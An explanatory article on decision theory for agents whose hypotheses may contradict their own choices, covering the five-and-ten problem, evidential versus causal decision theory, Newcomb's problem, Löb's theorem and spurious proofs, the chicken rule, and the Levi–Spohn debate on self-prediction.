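# Decision making under hypotheses that may contradict the agent's own future choices

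## What does it mean for a hypothesis to contradict the agent's own choice?

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, ought to choose among its available actions. In most versions of the theory, the agent supposes in turn that it takes each action, works out what would follow, and then takes the action with the best results. Since it will take only one action, its suppositions that it takes the others are false, and some of them may describe something that could not happen at all. A *hypothesis* is a candidate description of how the world is and what follows in it, to which the agent gives some weight. An *inconsistent hypothesis* is one that contradicts what the agent will in fact choose, the laws of nature, or logic.

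In the usual small example, an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill but not both, and it cares only about money, so it should take the 10. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use this "five-and-ten problem" to show that the comparison is harder to formalize than it looks. Their paper, *Embedded Agency*, surveys the obstacles facing agents that are part of the world they act on. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program with fixed code, and that it will take the 10. A complete description of the world includes that code, and one can compute from the code alone that the program takes the 10. Adding the sentence "the agent takes the 5" therefore makes the description contradictory. Yet the agent needs some view of what would happen if it took the 5, or it has no reason to prefer the 10.

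In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) noted that a deterministic procedure in a deterministic environment will select exactly one action. It is then unclear which actions it "could have taken", and how to construct a world in which a deterministic part does something that it does not do. They held that no satisfactory theory answered these questions.

### Three kinds of conflict

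A hypothesis can conflict with what the agent will later choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a driver offers her a ride to town if she will pay 1,000 dollars on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. The traveller would gladly act on the hypothesis "I accept, I am saved, and I pay". But if she would see nothing to gain by paying once she was safe, that hypothesis is wrong about her, and the driver will probably leave her in the desert. The obstacle is her own later choice, even though paying may be physically and logically possible. She does not yet control that choice, according to the common view given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. On this view, an agent directly controls only what she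 can do at will and at once, and she carries out a sequence of choices only by making each one when its time comes.

The hypothesis may instead conflict with physical law. If the laws of nature are deterministic, the laws and the past together determine what the agent does, so supposing a different action means supposing different laws or a different past. A world with different laws is physically impossible, while a world with a different past can obey the actual laws but contradicts what has already happened. Either world can still be coherent, because neither the laws of nature nor the events of the past are logically necessary.

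The strictest conflict is between the hypothesis and the output of the agent's own program. In a forum post, *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, a robot learns that its source code is "A" and takes action X. It later runs "A" on the observations it had at the time and gets X. When it chose, it had felt able to take action Y. That feeling is right only if there is a possible world in which "A", given the same observations, returns Y, and no such world exists. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case with arithmetic, since a function that gives one output on a certain input does so as necessarily as 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336. A *logical counterfactual* is a supposition about what would happen if a fixed computation had a different output from the one it has.

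A program's output and a machine's movement are different things, so it is logically possible for the arm to reach for the 5 although the code returns 10. A cosmic ray could strike the circuits, for example. But a hypothesis in which the robot is damaged is a poor guide to what it should do. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with an agent that will take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. When this agent supposes that it takes the best action, it concludes that something has corrupted it and that it should pay a large sum to have itself reset, so it assigns the action the wrong value.

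### Unnoticed conflicts and useful ones

An agent can entertain an inconsistent hypothesis without knowing it. According to *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), an action may seem "conceptually" possible to the agent before the choice when it is physically and logically impossible. Often the description leaves out too much for the conflict to show. "There are two bills on the table and the agent takes the 5" is consistent until the agent's code is added to the description. The agent may also have the full code but not have run it. As Soares and Fallenstein note, a reasoner can know the laws of logic and a program's source without knowing what the program returns. On one of the two accounts in the forum post, a choice is open only because of this ignorance, and with more time to compute, the agent would see a single possible action.

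Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this kind of ignorance. It assigns probability 1 to every logical truth, so an ideal reasoner that knows its own code also knows its own action. Demski and Garrabrant warn that real agents may have the same problem, since an agent can work out what it is about to do without being logically perfect.

An inconsistent hypothesis can still be useful. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares cite this as evidence that reasoning from an impossible supposition can be done, and they call the remaining difficulty technical rather than philosophical. The comparison only partly supports them, because the mathematician does not know which claim is contradictory,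 whereas an agent that has worked out its own action does know and must still assign a value to the alternative. The forum post is more pessimistic and argues that reasoning inside an incoherent world can go only so far before it reaches the contradiction.

Yudkowsky and Soares also regard the hypotheticals in a decision as tools for evaluating actions, not as possible worlds that exist independently of the mind. A hypothesis can be absurd and still lead to a good choice, as long as it gets the order of the actions right. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows that she will take the 10 and asks herself what would be true if she took the 5. She might answer, "I'd have to be blind!" This does no harm, because the 5 still comes out worse. But an absurd hypothesis can also make the worse action look better. In *5 and 10*, a short LessWrong wiki entry, an agent reasons that it always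 maximizes money, so if it chose the 5, the 5 would have to be the larger sum. Some formal agents even prove that the 10 is worth nothing to them, and take the 5.

### Expected utility, actions and policies

The usual measure of an action is its *expected utility*. A utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and the expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes the action:

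EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o), summed over the possible outcomes o.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has the example of a student who argues that studying is wasted effort if he will pass and wasted effort if he will fail, so that he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the result as settled whatever he does. Let passing be worth 100 to him and let studying cost him 10, and say that he passes with probability 0.9 if he studies and 0.5 if he does not:

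EU(study) = 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (−10) = 80  
EU(not study) = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

He should study. Once he sees this, he will study, so the second line is about something he does not do. The difficulty with inconsistent hypotheses is how to interpret the word "if" in the formula.

An *action* is one thing the agent does at one point, such as taking a bill. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. If the agent makes one observation with two possible results and then chooses between two actions, there are four possible policies. Different programs can implement the same policy, but each program implements only one, so an agent that holds its actual code fixed while supposing that it follows a different policy is supposing a contradiction.

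Choosing among policies can give a different result from choosing among actions. Soares and Fallenstein describe a blackmailer who can predict an artificial agent perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost the agent at least 150 million dollars unless it pays him 100 million, and he releases it only when he is quite sure that the agent will pay. An agent that picks its action after the release pays the 100 million to avoid losing at least 150 million. An agent that picks a policy sees that it loses 100 million if its policy is to pay, and nothing if its policy is to refuse, because the blackmailer then never releases the virus. To see the merit of refusing, the agent has to consider how it would respond to a release that its own policy makes impossible.

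### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers disagree about how to read the "if". *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest expected utility when its occurrence is treated as information. It replaces P(o if a) with the conditional probability P(o | a), the probability of the outcome given that the action has occurred. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the rule of choosing the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. One way to make CDT precise is to draw a diagram of what causes what, cut the links between the action and its own causes, set the action to the value under consideration, and trace the effects forward. The supposed action then happens without the causes that would normally bring it about.

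For many everyday choices, the student's included, the two rules agree. The standard case in which they part is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds 1,000 dollars and an opaque box that holds either 1,000,000 dollars or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor, right 99% of the time in the past, has already put the million in the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. The payoffs in dollars are:

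| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

Under EDT the agent takes one box. Given that she takes one, the million is there with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is 990,000 dollars. Given that she takes both, it is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000 dollars. Under CDT she takes both boxes, because her choice cannot affect what is already in the opaque box. If p is her probability that the opaque box is full, taking one box is worth p × 1,000,000 dollars, and taking both is worth 1,000 dollars more, whatever p is.

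Those who favour one box point out that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. Many would grant that it is wise to develop a disposition to take one box before facing the problem, but would still call taking one box a mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, CDT is the prevailing view among those who distinguish the two theories.

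If the predictor is infallible, the 0 and the 1,001,000 in the table are impossible, yet the argument for taking both boxes uses both figures because it compares the payoffs within each column. Soares and Fallenstein object to the same step in a related case, in which two identical programs must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. Under CDT, each program considers situations in which one cooperates and the other does not, although identical programs cannot differ. The philosopher Howard Sobel defends the comparison in Newcomb's problem by arguing that, even when the prediction is certain, an agent who takes one box would have done better by taking both. The set-up rules out the case he describes, so one may reasonably doubt whether it should count. But impossible cases cannot be the whole of the dispute, because the two theories still disagree when the predictor is 99% accurate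 and every entry in the table is possible.

### Agents outside and inside their environment

Much of the theory of rational agents avoids inconsistent hypotheses by placing the agent outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is a function from button presses to pictures on a screen. It fixes a result for every button, including those Alexei never presses, and contains no facts about which one he will press. He can therefore compare the buttons without contradicting anything. Emmy, their other character, lives inside the environment she is trying to improve, so a complete description of that environment includes her choice.

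AIXI, developed by Marcus Hutter, is the best-known mathematical model of an agent like Alexei. It gives weight to every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a "Cartesian dualist" because it treats its environment as separate from itself, and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it. Events in a real program's environment can overwrite its policy, because its computations obey the same physics as everything around it.

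*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an environment from a universe. A hypothesis about an environment predicts what the agent will observe given its actions, while a hypothesis about a universe includes the agent and predicts its actions too. Only a hypothesis about a universe can be wrong about the agent's current action. But even an agent outside the environment it models can have plans that conflict with its later decisions, because it may plan on a future action that it will not take when the time comes.

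The five-and-ten problem looks trivial on paper because whoever poses it describes the two bills first and then supplies an agent, and can always supply a different one. The description leaves a gap in the world for the agent, and Demski and Garrabrant observe that making this gap is most of the work. An agent inside the world cannot observe how outcomes depend on its choice, because it sees only the choice it makes. Demski and Garrabrant allow that there may be no "correct" answers about the actions it does not take, yet intelligent agents still decide somehow, and usually pick up the 10.

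Such an agent then faces three questions. How should it evaluate an action it will not take, if a full description of it taking that action contradicts itself? Can it identify the inconsistent hypotheses in advance, when doing so may require knowing what it will choose? And if it cannot discard them, what approximate utility can it assign them that still ranks the actions correctly?

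## Why does ordinary expected-utility reasoning break down here?

Under EDT, the "if" in the expected-utility formula stands for a conditional probability, which is a ratio:

P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

If the agent is certain that it will not take action a, then P(a) is 0. The probability of "o and a" cannot be larger than P(a), so it is 0 too, and the ratio P(o and a)/P(a) is 0/0, which has no value. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent in the five-and-ten problem has this problem as soon as it knows that it will take the 10. Its expected utility for taking the 5 is then undefined rather than low. Soares and Fallenstein explain that a sufficiently accurate description of a deterministic world gives probability 0 to each action that the agent will not in fact take, so conditioning can evaluate only the action that the agent will take.

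An agent's certainty about its own action would do little harm if the agent were always certain of taking the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Eve, who follows EDT and can take either 1 dollar or 100 dollars. If Eve is certain that she will take the 1, she cannot assign any value to taking the 100, so she takes the 1. Her belief turns out to be correct, although she had no independent reason to hold it.

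CDT avoids the division because it sets the action in a causal diagram instead of conditioning on it. But this requires a diagram in which the action is a single item. Soares and Fallenstein object that an accurate description of a machine would contain no such item, only transistors whose joint behaviour amounts to an action. One can draw a simpler diagram without the transistors, but it may omit something that matters. If the machine can overheat and some actions need more computation than others, an action's risk of overheating the machine depends on the parts that the diagram leaves out. They think it plausible that a better diagram could handle such cases, but they do not know how to draw it.

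### Actions that signal a malfunction

Any computer can malfunction, so an agent can give every action some small probability instead of being completely certain of its own. The ratio then has a value, but that value can be badly wrong, as in Soares and Fallenstein's case of an agent that takes the best action only if cosmic rays hit it.

Yudkowsky and Soares put numbers on a similar case. Eve again chooses between 1 dollar and 100 dollars. With a tiny probability, a cosmic ray strikes her brain and makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns that this has happened, she must pay 1,000 dollars for a hospital check-up. Suppose she is sure that she would take the 1 if no ray struck. Then she takes the 100 only when a ray does strike, and her expected utilities are:

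EU(take 1) = 1  
EU(take 100) = 100 − 1,000 = −900

So she takes the 1. The rarity of the rays doesn't matter, because conditioning on taking the 100 means assuming that the rare event has happened.

This can happen even if Eve is slightly less sure that she will take the 1. Let r be the probability that a ray has struck, given that she takes the 100. Taking the 100 is then worth 100 − 1,000r, which is less than 1 whenever r is above 0.099. If rays strike one time in a million, r is above 0.099 whenever Eve's probability of taking the 100 without a ray is below about nine in a million. If that probability is one in a thousand instead, r falls to about 0.001 and the 100 is worth about 99, so she takes it. If she starts out sure that she will take the 100, then taking the 1 would indicate a ray, so the 1 is worth 1 − 1,000 = −999. Whichever action Eve expects to take, it has the higher expected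 utility if she is certain enough beforehand that she will take it.

CDT gives the right answer here. It intervenes on Eve's action, which leaves the chance of a ray at one in a million whichever option she chooses. The expected cost of a check-up is therefore a tenth of a cent either way, and taking the $100 comes out $99 ahead. Soares and Fallenstein attribute EDT's error to conditioning on the action, which picks up correlations with the action's possible causes as well as its effects.

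The same error can cost an agent money without any malfunction. In another of their cases, an artificial agent that trades stocks thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it 150 million dollars. A researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the agent perfectly. He sends it a message asking for 100 million dollars in exactly two situations: there is no scandal and he predicts that it will pay, or there is a scandal and he predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this. An agent that follows EDT reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses 100 million, and if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses 150 million. So it pays, although paying has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Before any message arrives, such an agent can expect to lose 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = 100.2 million dollars, while an agent that would refuse can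 expect to lose only 0.004 × 150 = 0.6 million.

### An agent that searches for proofs

An agent can also do without conditional probabilities and try to prove what each action leads to. Suppose it has its own source code and the code of its environment, and that it reasons in a formal system, meaning a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof. Nothing in this method divides by zero. Demski and Garrabrant give an example, which in outline is:

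```
A():   search for proofs, up to a time limit, of sentences of the form
           (A()=5 → U()=x) and (A()=10 → U()=y),   x, y in {0, 5, 10}
       if the search finds one with x > y, return 5
       otherwise return 10

U():   return A()
```

A() is the agent's choice, U() is the payoff, which is whatever bill the agent takes, and the arrow means "implies". Each program can refer to the other's code through quining, a standard technique. The agent searches for a proof that ranks the 5 above the 10. It takes the 5 if it finds one and the 10 otherwise. If the search is long enough, the agent always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though the 10 is worth more.

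This happens because of the way logic treats "implies". The arrow is the *material conditional*, which is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false. If the first half is false, the whole sentence is true, whatever the second half may be. Suppose the agent takes the 5 and receives 5 dollars:

| Sentence | First half | Second half | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A()=5 → U()=5 | true | true | true |
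| A()=5 → U()=0 | true | false | false |
| A()=10 → U()=10 | false | false | true |
| A()=10 → U()=0 | false | false | true |

The last two sentences assign different payoffs to taking the 10, and both are true. In English, "if I took the 10, I would get nothing" is a claim about what taking the bill would lead to. A material conditional is true whenever its antecedent is false, regardless of what the action would lead to, so if the agent takes the 5, every sentence beginning "A()=10 →" is true.

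### Löb's theorem and the spurious proof

The other ingredient is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable in the system". *Löb's theorem* is that if the system proves □P → P, then it proves P. In symbols:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, even a trustworthy system can prove □P → P (if the system proves P, then P is true) only for sentences P that it can already prove. Much of this work began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), the institute relied on the theorem so often because it shows the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

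The theorem is easy to misuse. A puzzle in *The Cartoon Guide to Löb’s Theorem* derives from it that every statement without a proof is true, and hence that 2 = 1. The mistake is to take □P → P as an assumption, when the theorem applies only if the system can prove it from its axioms. Most of the argument about the five-and-ten agent therefore goes into showing that the system can prove □P → P for one particular sentence. Let P be:

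(A()=5 → U()=5) and (A()=10 → U()=0)

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent's search, if it is long enough, finds a proof of P. Here x is 5 and y is 0, so x is greater than y and the agent returns 5.
3. The payoff equals the bill taken, so U() = 5, and the first part of P is true.
4. The agent does not return 10, so the second part of P is a material conditional with a false first half, and it is true.
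5. So P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if P is provable, then P. They use nothing beyond the code of the two programs, so the system can go through the same steps and prove □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
8. The agent finds this proof and takes the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. Every step is valid, but P is true only because the agent does not take the 10, so P does not show what the 10 is worth.

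The argument does not work equally well for the 10. The agent returns 5 if it finds even one proof with x greater than y, but returns 10 only if it finds none. Suppose the system can prove that the 10 pays 10 and the 5 pays 0. It would still have to rule out a proof that ranks the 5 higher, which requires assuming its own consistency, because an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that it is consistent. A reader raised this question in the comments on an online version of the survey *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018). Demski answered that if the agent checked first for proofs favouring the 10, the same reasoning would make it take the 10. The agent's choice therefore depends on how its code is written, not on the size of the bills. He added that people who build theorem provers do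 not usually consider that the order of the search might affect which theorems are true.

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, challenges line 2 on the grounds that P could be provable but have no proof short enough for this search to find. Without a time limit, an agent that looks only for a proof of P either takes the 5 or runs forever, as the post notes, so its failure to take the 10 is no surprise. The post is right that a proof may be too long to find, which is why the result holds only for a long enough search. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem places no limit on proof length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version for agents with limited memory and processing speed, which is the kind of result that a search with a time limit requires.

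Another reader objected that the agent was badly written, since nothing in its code tells it to choose the largest payoff. Demski agreed that the code does not compute a maximum, but said that someone unaware of spurious proofs could easily write such an agent, and that people had seriously proposed something like it. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) describes a more natural design by Vladimir Slepnev. This agent looks for a proof of each action's payoff, then takes the action with the highest proven payoff. It has the same weakness, because it might prove that taking the 10 yields 1 and taking the 5 yields 5, then take the 5 and so make both statements true.

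Fallenstein attributes the weakness to comparing actions. Suppose a system that proves only truths proves a statement of the form "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff". If the agent does take the action, the stated payoff must be correct. An agent that accepts any action it can prove will bring at least 7 dollars is therefore safe, and here it can only take the 10. But most agents do compare actions, even if they do not look for the best one. Fallenstein considers an agent that keeps to a fallback option, say the 10, unless it can prove that something else is better. This agent can prove that the fallback pays 1 and switch to the 5, which makes the proven statement true because the agent does not take the 10.

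### Searching for short proofs first

One repair is to drop the default and have the agent search proofs from shortest to longest, acting on the first one that ranks the two bills. This works in the simple universe above because the proof that the 5 pays 5 and the 10 pays 10 is only a few lines long, so the agent finds this genuine proof early and takes the 10.

This reasoning fails when the universe is harder to predict. A genuine proof has to follow the computation that leads from taking the 10 to the payoff, so it gets longer as that computation does, while a spurious proof can skip the computation because it relies only on the agent not taking the 10. Replacing the universe with a more complicated program that gives the same payoffs can therefore make the shortest proof spurious.

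*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes such a case. Updateless decision theory (UDT) tells an agent to act as its earlier self would have committed it to act. In the example, action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and if the agent finds the proof valid, it takes whichever action is best according to the proof. Slepnev designs the program to look for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and every other action yields at most 5. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so the agent checks it, finds no error, and takes action 1. Slepnev concludes that insisting on valid arguments is not enough, since valid arguments can lead an agent to take any action.

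The same thing can happen even if nobody rigs the search. Slepnev adds a long computation that runs before the universe pays the 10. This makes the genuine proof much longer but leaves the spurious one about the same length, so a search that begins with actions likely to have short proofs may well find the spurious one. He also notes that if the long computation ended in a payoff of 0, the agent might correctly reject that branch because of a spurious proof. A good choice is therefore weak evidence of sound reasoning.

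A short proof can also mislead when the system cannot refute the action. In *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, is consistent, and 0 if it is not. Action 2 pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that action 1 pays 10. Almost all mathematicians accept that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so action 1 ought to pay 10. Yet there is a short proof that it pays 0. If the agent takes action 1, Peano arithmetic must prove that the agent takes it and receives 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency, so action 1 pays 0. The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The post argues for trusting the intuition that action 1 would not really have paid 0.

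### Adding uncertainty

People often suggest that uncertainty will solve the problem, since even an agent that knows its code perfectly cannot be sure of its hardware or its situation. Demski and Garrabrant reply that the spurious proof often survives. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that it faces the five-and-ten problem, and that in the remaining 5% of cases it receives 5 dollars whatever it does. Within the 95%, it can still find a proof that the 10 pays nothing:

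EU(take 5) = 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 5  
EU(take 10) = 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.25

Taking the 10 would have the higher expected utility only if, in the unlikely case, it paid over 95 dollars more than taking the 5. Uncertainty about hardware brings back the problem of Eve and the cosmic rays.

In a more careful version, given in the comments on the online post, the agent takes each bill with nonzero probability. Suppose it finds the spurious proof and takes the 5 with probability 1 − ε and the 10 with probability ε, for some tiny ε. Its expected payoff would be 5 − 5ε dollars if the 10 paid nothing, but it is actually 5 + 5ε, so the spurious sentence would be false and the argument would stop at line 5. Garrabrant replied that this agent does sometimes take the 10, which is a form of exploration and not just uncertainty.

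Garrabrant also gave a case where the problem comes back through the environment. Two identical agents each face the two bills, and both get nothing if their choices differ. Each agent ignores proofs about its own choice, because it always has some chance of doing otherwise, and it takes the 5 if its other proofs conflict. It can still use Löb's theorem to prove that its twin takes the 5, which again makes the 10 look worthless. The commenter answered that the twin's choice is random too, so no such proof exists. That may well save the proposal here, but only because the randomness extends to a part of the world outside the agent.

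### Why the error persists

In each of these failures, the agent either assigns no value to the better action or assigns one that is far too low, so it does not take that action and never observes its payoff. Taking the 1 also gives Eve more reason to expect that she will take it next time. An agent that overrates an action, by contrast, tends to discover its mistake, because it takes the action and gets less than it expected.

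Thinking longer does not help an agent that relies on proofs either, because taking the 5 makes "A()=10 → U()=0" true and leaves no mistake in its reasoning for the agent to find. LessWrong defines *spurious counterfactuals* as low evaluations of an action that an agent can prove only because they are self-fulfilling.

Some remedies act on the agent's knowledge of its own choice. Under the chicken rule, the agent immediately takes any action it proves it will not take. Epsilon-exploration makes it try each action occasionally and unpredictably. Demski says in the online discussion that an agent can also avoid this trap by looking for the highest payoff it can prove, but that method fails in another problem, Troll Bridge. People seem to manage without these methods. One reader of the post said that when he imagines taking the worse option, he is "selectively blind" to the fact that he would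 never take it. Demski agreed that many people share this intuition, and said the problem is to define this blindness precisely enough for an agent to get good results from it reliably.

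## Can the agent tell in advance which hypotheses are inconsistent?

An agent that could identify its inconsistent hypotheses in advance could set them aside or treat them differently, but this is only partly possible. A hypothesis stated in a formal system is inconsistent if a contradiction follows from it, and any proof of a contradiction is a finite text that a machine can check. A machine that searches all possible proofs in order of length will eventually find a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the search runs forever without ever showing that it can stop.

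No method can determine, for every hypothesis, whether it is consistent. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program eventually stops. For any program, we can add to the axioms of arithmetic the hypothesis that it never stops. If the program does stop, a step-by-step record of its run refutes the hypothesis. If it never stops, the hypothesis is true and therefore consistent with the axioms. A procedure that recognized every consistent hypothesis, run alongside a search for contradictions, would therefore determine which programs stop, which Turing proved impossible.

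The theorem is about hypotheses in general, and a choice between two bills is a much simpler case. If the agent's program always stops, anyone who has the code can find the inconsistent hypothesis by running it. The agent could run its own code too, but it would already have made the choice by the time the run finished. To use the information, it would need a faster way to work out what it will decide.

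### An agent that does the opposite

For some agents there is no such shortcut. Suppose that an agent D contains a routine, PREDICT, which takes the code of a program and returns the bill that the program will take:

```
D():   p = PREDICT(code of D)
       if p = 5, return 10
       if p = 10, return 5
```

D takes the 10 if PREDICT returns 5, and the 5 if PREDICT returns 10. If PREDICT never returns anything, D never acts, and PREDICT still hasn't made a correct prediction. So no routine that D consults in this way can predict D. This is a *diagonal argument*, and Turing's proof has the same form. The name comes from a table of programs against their inputs, in which the contrary program reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program receives its own code.

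Ismael gives a version without code in *The Open Universe*. Engineers build a computer to answer every question of physical fact, and someone asks it whether the answer it is about to display is "no". Whether it displays "yes" or "no", the other word was the correct answer. Yet which word appears on a screen is an ordinary fact, and any other computer could answer the question truthfully, as could this one at any other time.

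The argument therefore still allows a second machine to predict D perfectly by running it, PREDICT included, provided that the machine has enough time and does not pass its answer to D. Size also limits what an agent can predict. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a complete model of an agent would have to be as big as the agent, so an agent that must also model the rest of the world has no room for a complete model of itself. A large agent can still hold a complete model of a smaller one, or a simplified model of itself, though the simplified version may choose differently.

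In a small enough problem, one can simply check every case. An agent that hears a prediction before choosing between two bills can respond in only four ways:

| How the agent responds | Predictions that come true |
|---|---|
| Takes the 5 whatever it hears | "5" |
| Takes the 10 whatever it hears | "10" |
| Does what it hears | "5" and "10" |
| Does the opposite | none |

Someone who knows how the agent responds to predictions can check which of the two would come true. If the agent does the opposite of what it hears, then, as Demski and Garrabrant note, either the predictor is not accurate or it does not reveal its prediction. An agent that does what it hears has a different problem, because the predictor can make it take either bill by choosing which prediction to announce. But the agent determines how it responds, and if it takes the 10 whatever it hears, an accurate predictor can only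 announce the 10.

### The chicken rule

An agent can also make itself contrary on purpose, so that it never proves which action it will avoid. The chicken rule, which makes an agent take any action that it proves it will not take, has this effect. In outline:

```
A():   for each action a:
           search, up to a time limit, for a proof that A() ≠ a
           if the search finds one, return a
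       otherwise compare the actions and return the best
```

Assume that the agent's proof system is sound, which means that it proves only true sentences.

1. Suppose that the search finds a proof that A() ≠ a.
2. By its code, the agent then returns a, so A() = a.
3. The system has therefore proved a false sentence, which a sound system cannot do.
4. So the search never finds such a proof, for any action.

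Consistency is enough for this conclusion if the system can verify finite computations. Such a system could check the agent's run and prove that A() = a, which would contradict the proof in line 1.

So an agent with sound axioms never has to carry out the chicken rule. When it compares its actions, each is consistent with everything it has been able to prove, but not every action is consistent with its code. Because the program stops, a full record of its run proves which action it takes, but that proof is too long for the search to reach. The rule therefore keeps the agent from identifying its inconsistent hypotheses before it has compared its options.

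In the five-and-ten problem, the chicken rule blocks the spurious proof that taking the 10 pays 0. The payoff program is so simple that the system can easily prove that taking the 10 pays 10. If it could also prove that taking the 10 pays 0, the two results together would prove that the agent does not take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, contradicting the proof. A sound system therefore does not prove that taking the 10 pays 0, as long as the search under the chicken rule is long enough to include the combined proof.

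But an action can be consistent with everything the agent has proved and still have an absurd predicted payoff. In the Peano arithmetic example, the system could not refute the better action, yet it proved that the action paid 0. In the five-and-ten problem, a short, genuine proof of what the 10 pays protected the agent, but an agent in a complicated environment may not have such a proof.

The rule also relies on the agent's axioms being true. Suppose the agent can burn both bills, and a cautious designer adds the axiom that it never burns money. The agent then proves that it will not burn the bills, so the rule makes it burn them, and the axiom is false.

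### Levi and Spohn on predicting one's own choice

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people face a similar restriction. Wolfgang Spohn wrote in 1977 that probably anyone would find it absurd to have subjective probabilities for things under one's own control. Isaac Levi's slogan for this view was "deliberation crowds out prediction."

*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) separates a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person choosing among options should regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything she fully believes. The chicken rule imposes much the same requirement on an agent that searches for proofs. The strong thesis is that the person should not assign any probability to her taking a particular option.

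The weak thesis alone would not prevent division by zero, because something can have probability 0 and still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads settles at one half with probability 1, but it is possible that it never does. The strong thesis removes the division, because there is no P(a) to divide by. Levi accepts theories that evaluate an option by the probabilities of its consequences given that option, without giving the option itself a probability. These conditional probabilities must then be basic quantities, not ratios, which leaves open what they should be for an action the agent will not take.

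Levi's argument for the strong thesis uses the common idea that a person's probability for an event is her fair betting rate. If 70 cents is her fair price for a bet that pays 1 dollar if it rains, her probability of rain is 0.7. Now let her choose between red wine, worth 6 to her, and white wine, worth 5, and offer her a bet that costs P and pays S if she has the red. She has four options:

| | Accepts the bet | Refuses the bet |
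|---|---|---|
| Has the red | 6 + S − P | 6 |
| Has the white | 5 − P | 5 |

At any price below S, she does best to accept the bet and have the red. Her fair price is therefore S, and her betting rate is S/S = 1, however undecided she felt before the offer. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will have the red. By the weak thesis, the white is then not among her options. The same reasoning applies to any choice, so the available options are always just the best ones, and a rule for choosing well has nothing to exclude. Levi gives up the probabilities to avoid this result. He grants that having them involves no contradiction, but thinks they would be no use in deciding.

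In Spohn's version of the argument, the odds do not matter in a bet on one's own action. Suppose someone offers the same person a bet that she will have the white. If it costs 1.50 and pays 3, she gains 1.50 by accepting it and having the white, for a total of 6.50. This is better than the red, so she accepts. If the bet costs 0.01 and pays 1, she would gain only 0.99, for a total of 5.99. This is worse than the red, so she refuses the bet and has the red. She accepts even odds but refuses 99 to 1, so no betting rate describes her behaviour. All that matters to her is whether the gain exceeds the 1 by which she prefers the red.

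### Replies to the betting argument

Wlodek Rabinowicz examined both arguments in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) and concluded that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. In one objection, which Levi quotes, a person with any doubt about whether she will have the red may be wary of paying almost the whole stake for the bet, since she could lose the price and has next to nothing to gain. Levi answers that "accept the bet and have the red" is by assumption a single option under her control, so she can have no such doubt. If she does doubt it, she is not now choosing the wine, and he allows her to assign a probability to having the red. His answer works if she decides on the bet and the wine at the same moment, but even a short delay between the two decisions gives her reason to wonder what she will do, and then Rabinowicz's objection applies.

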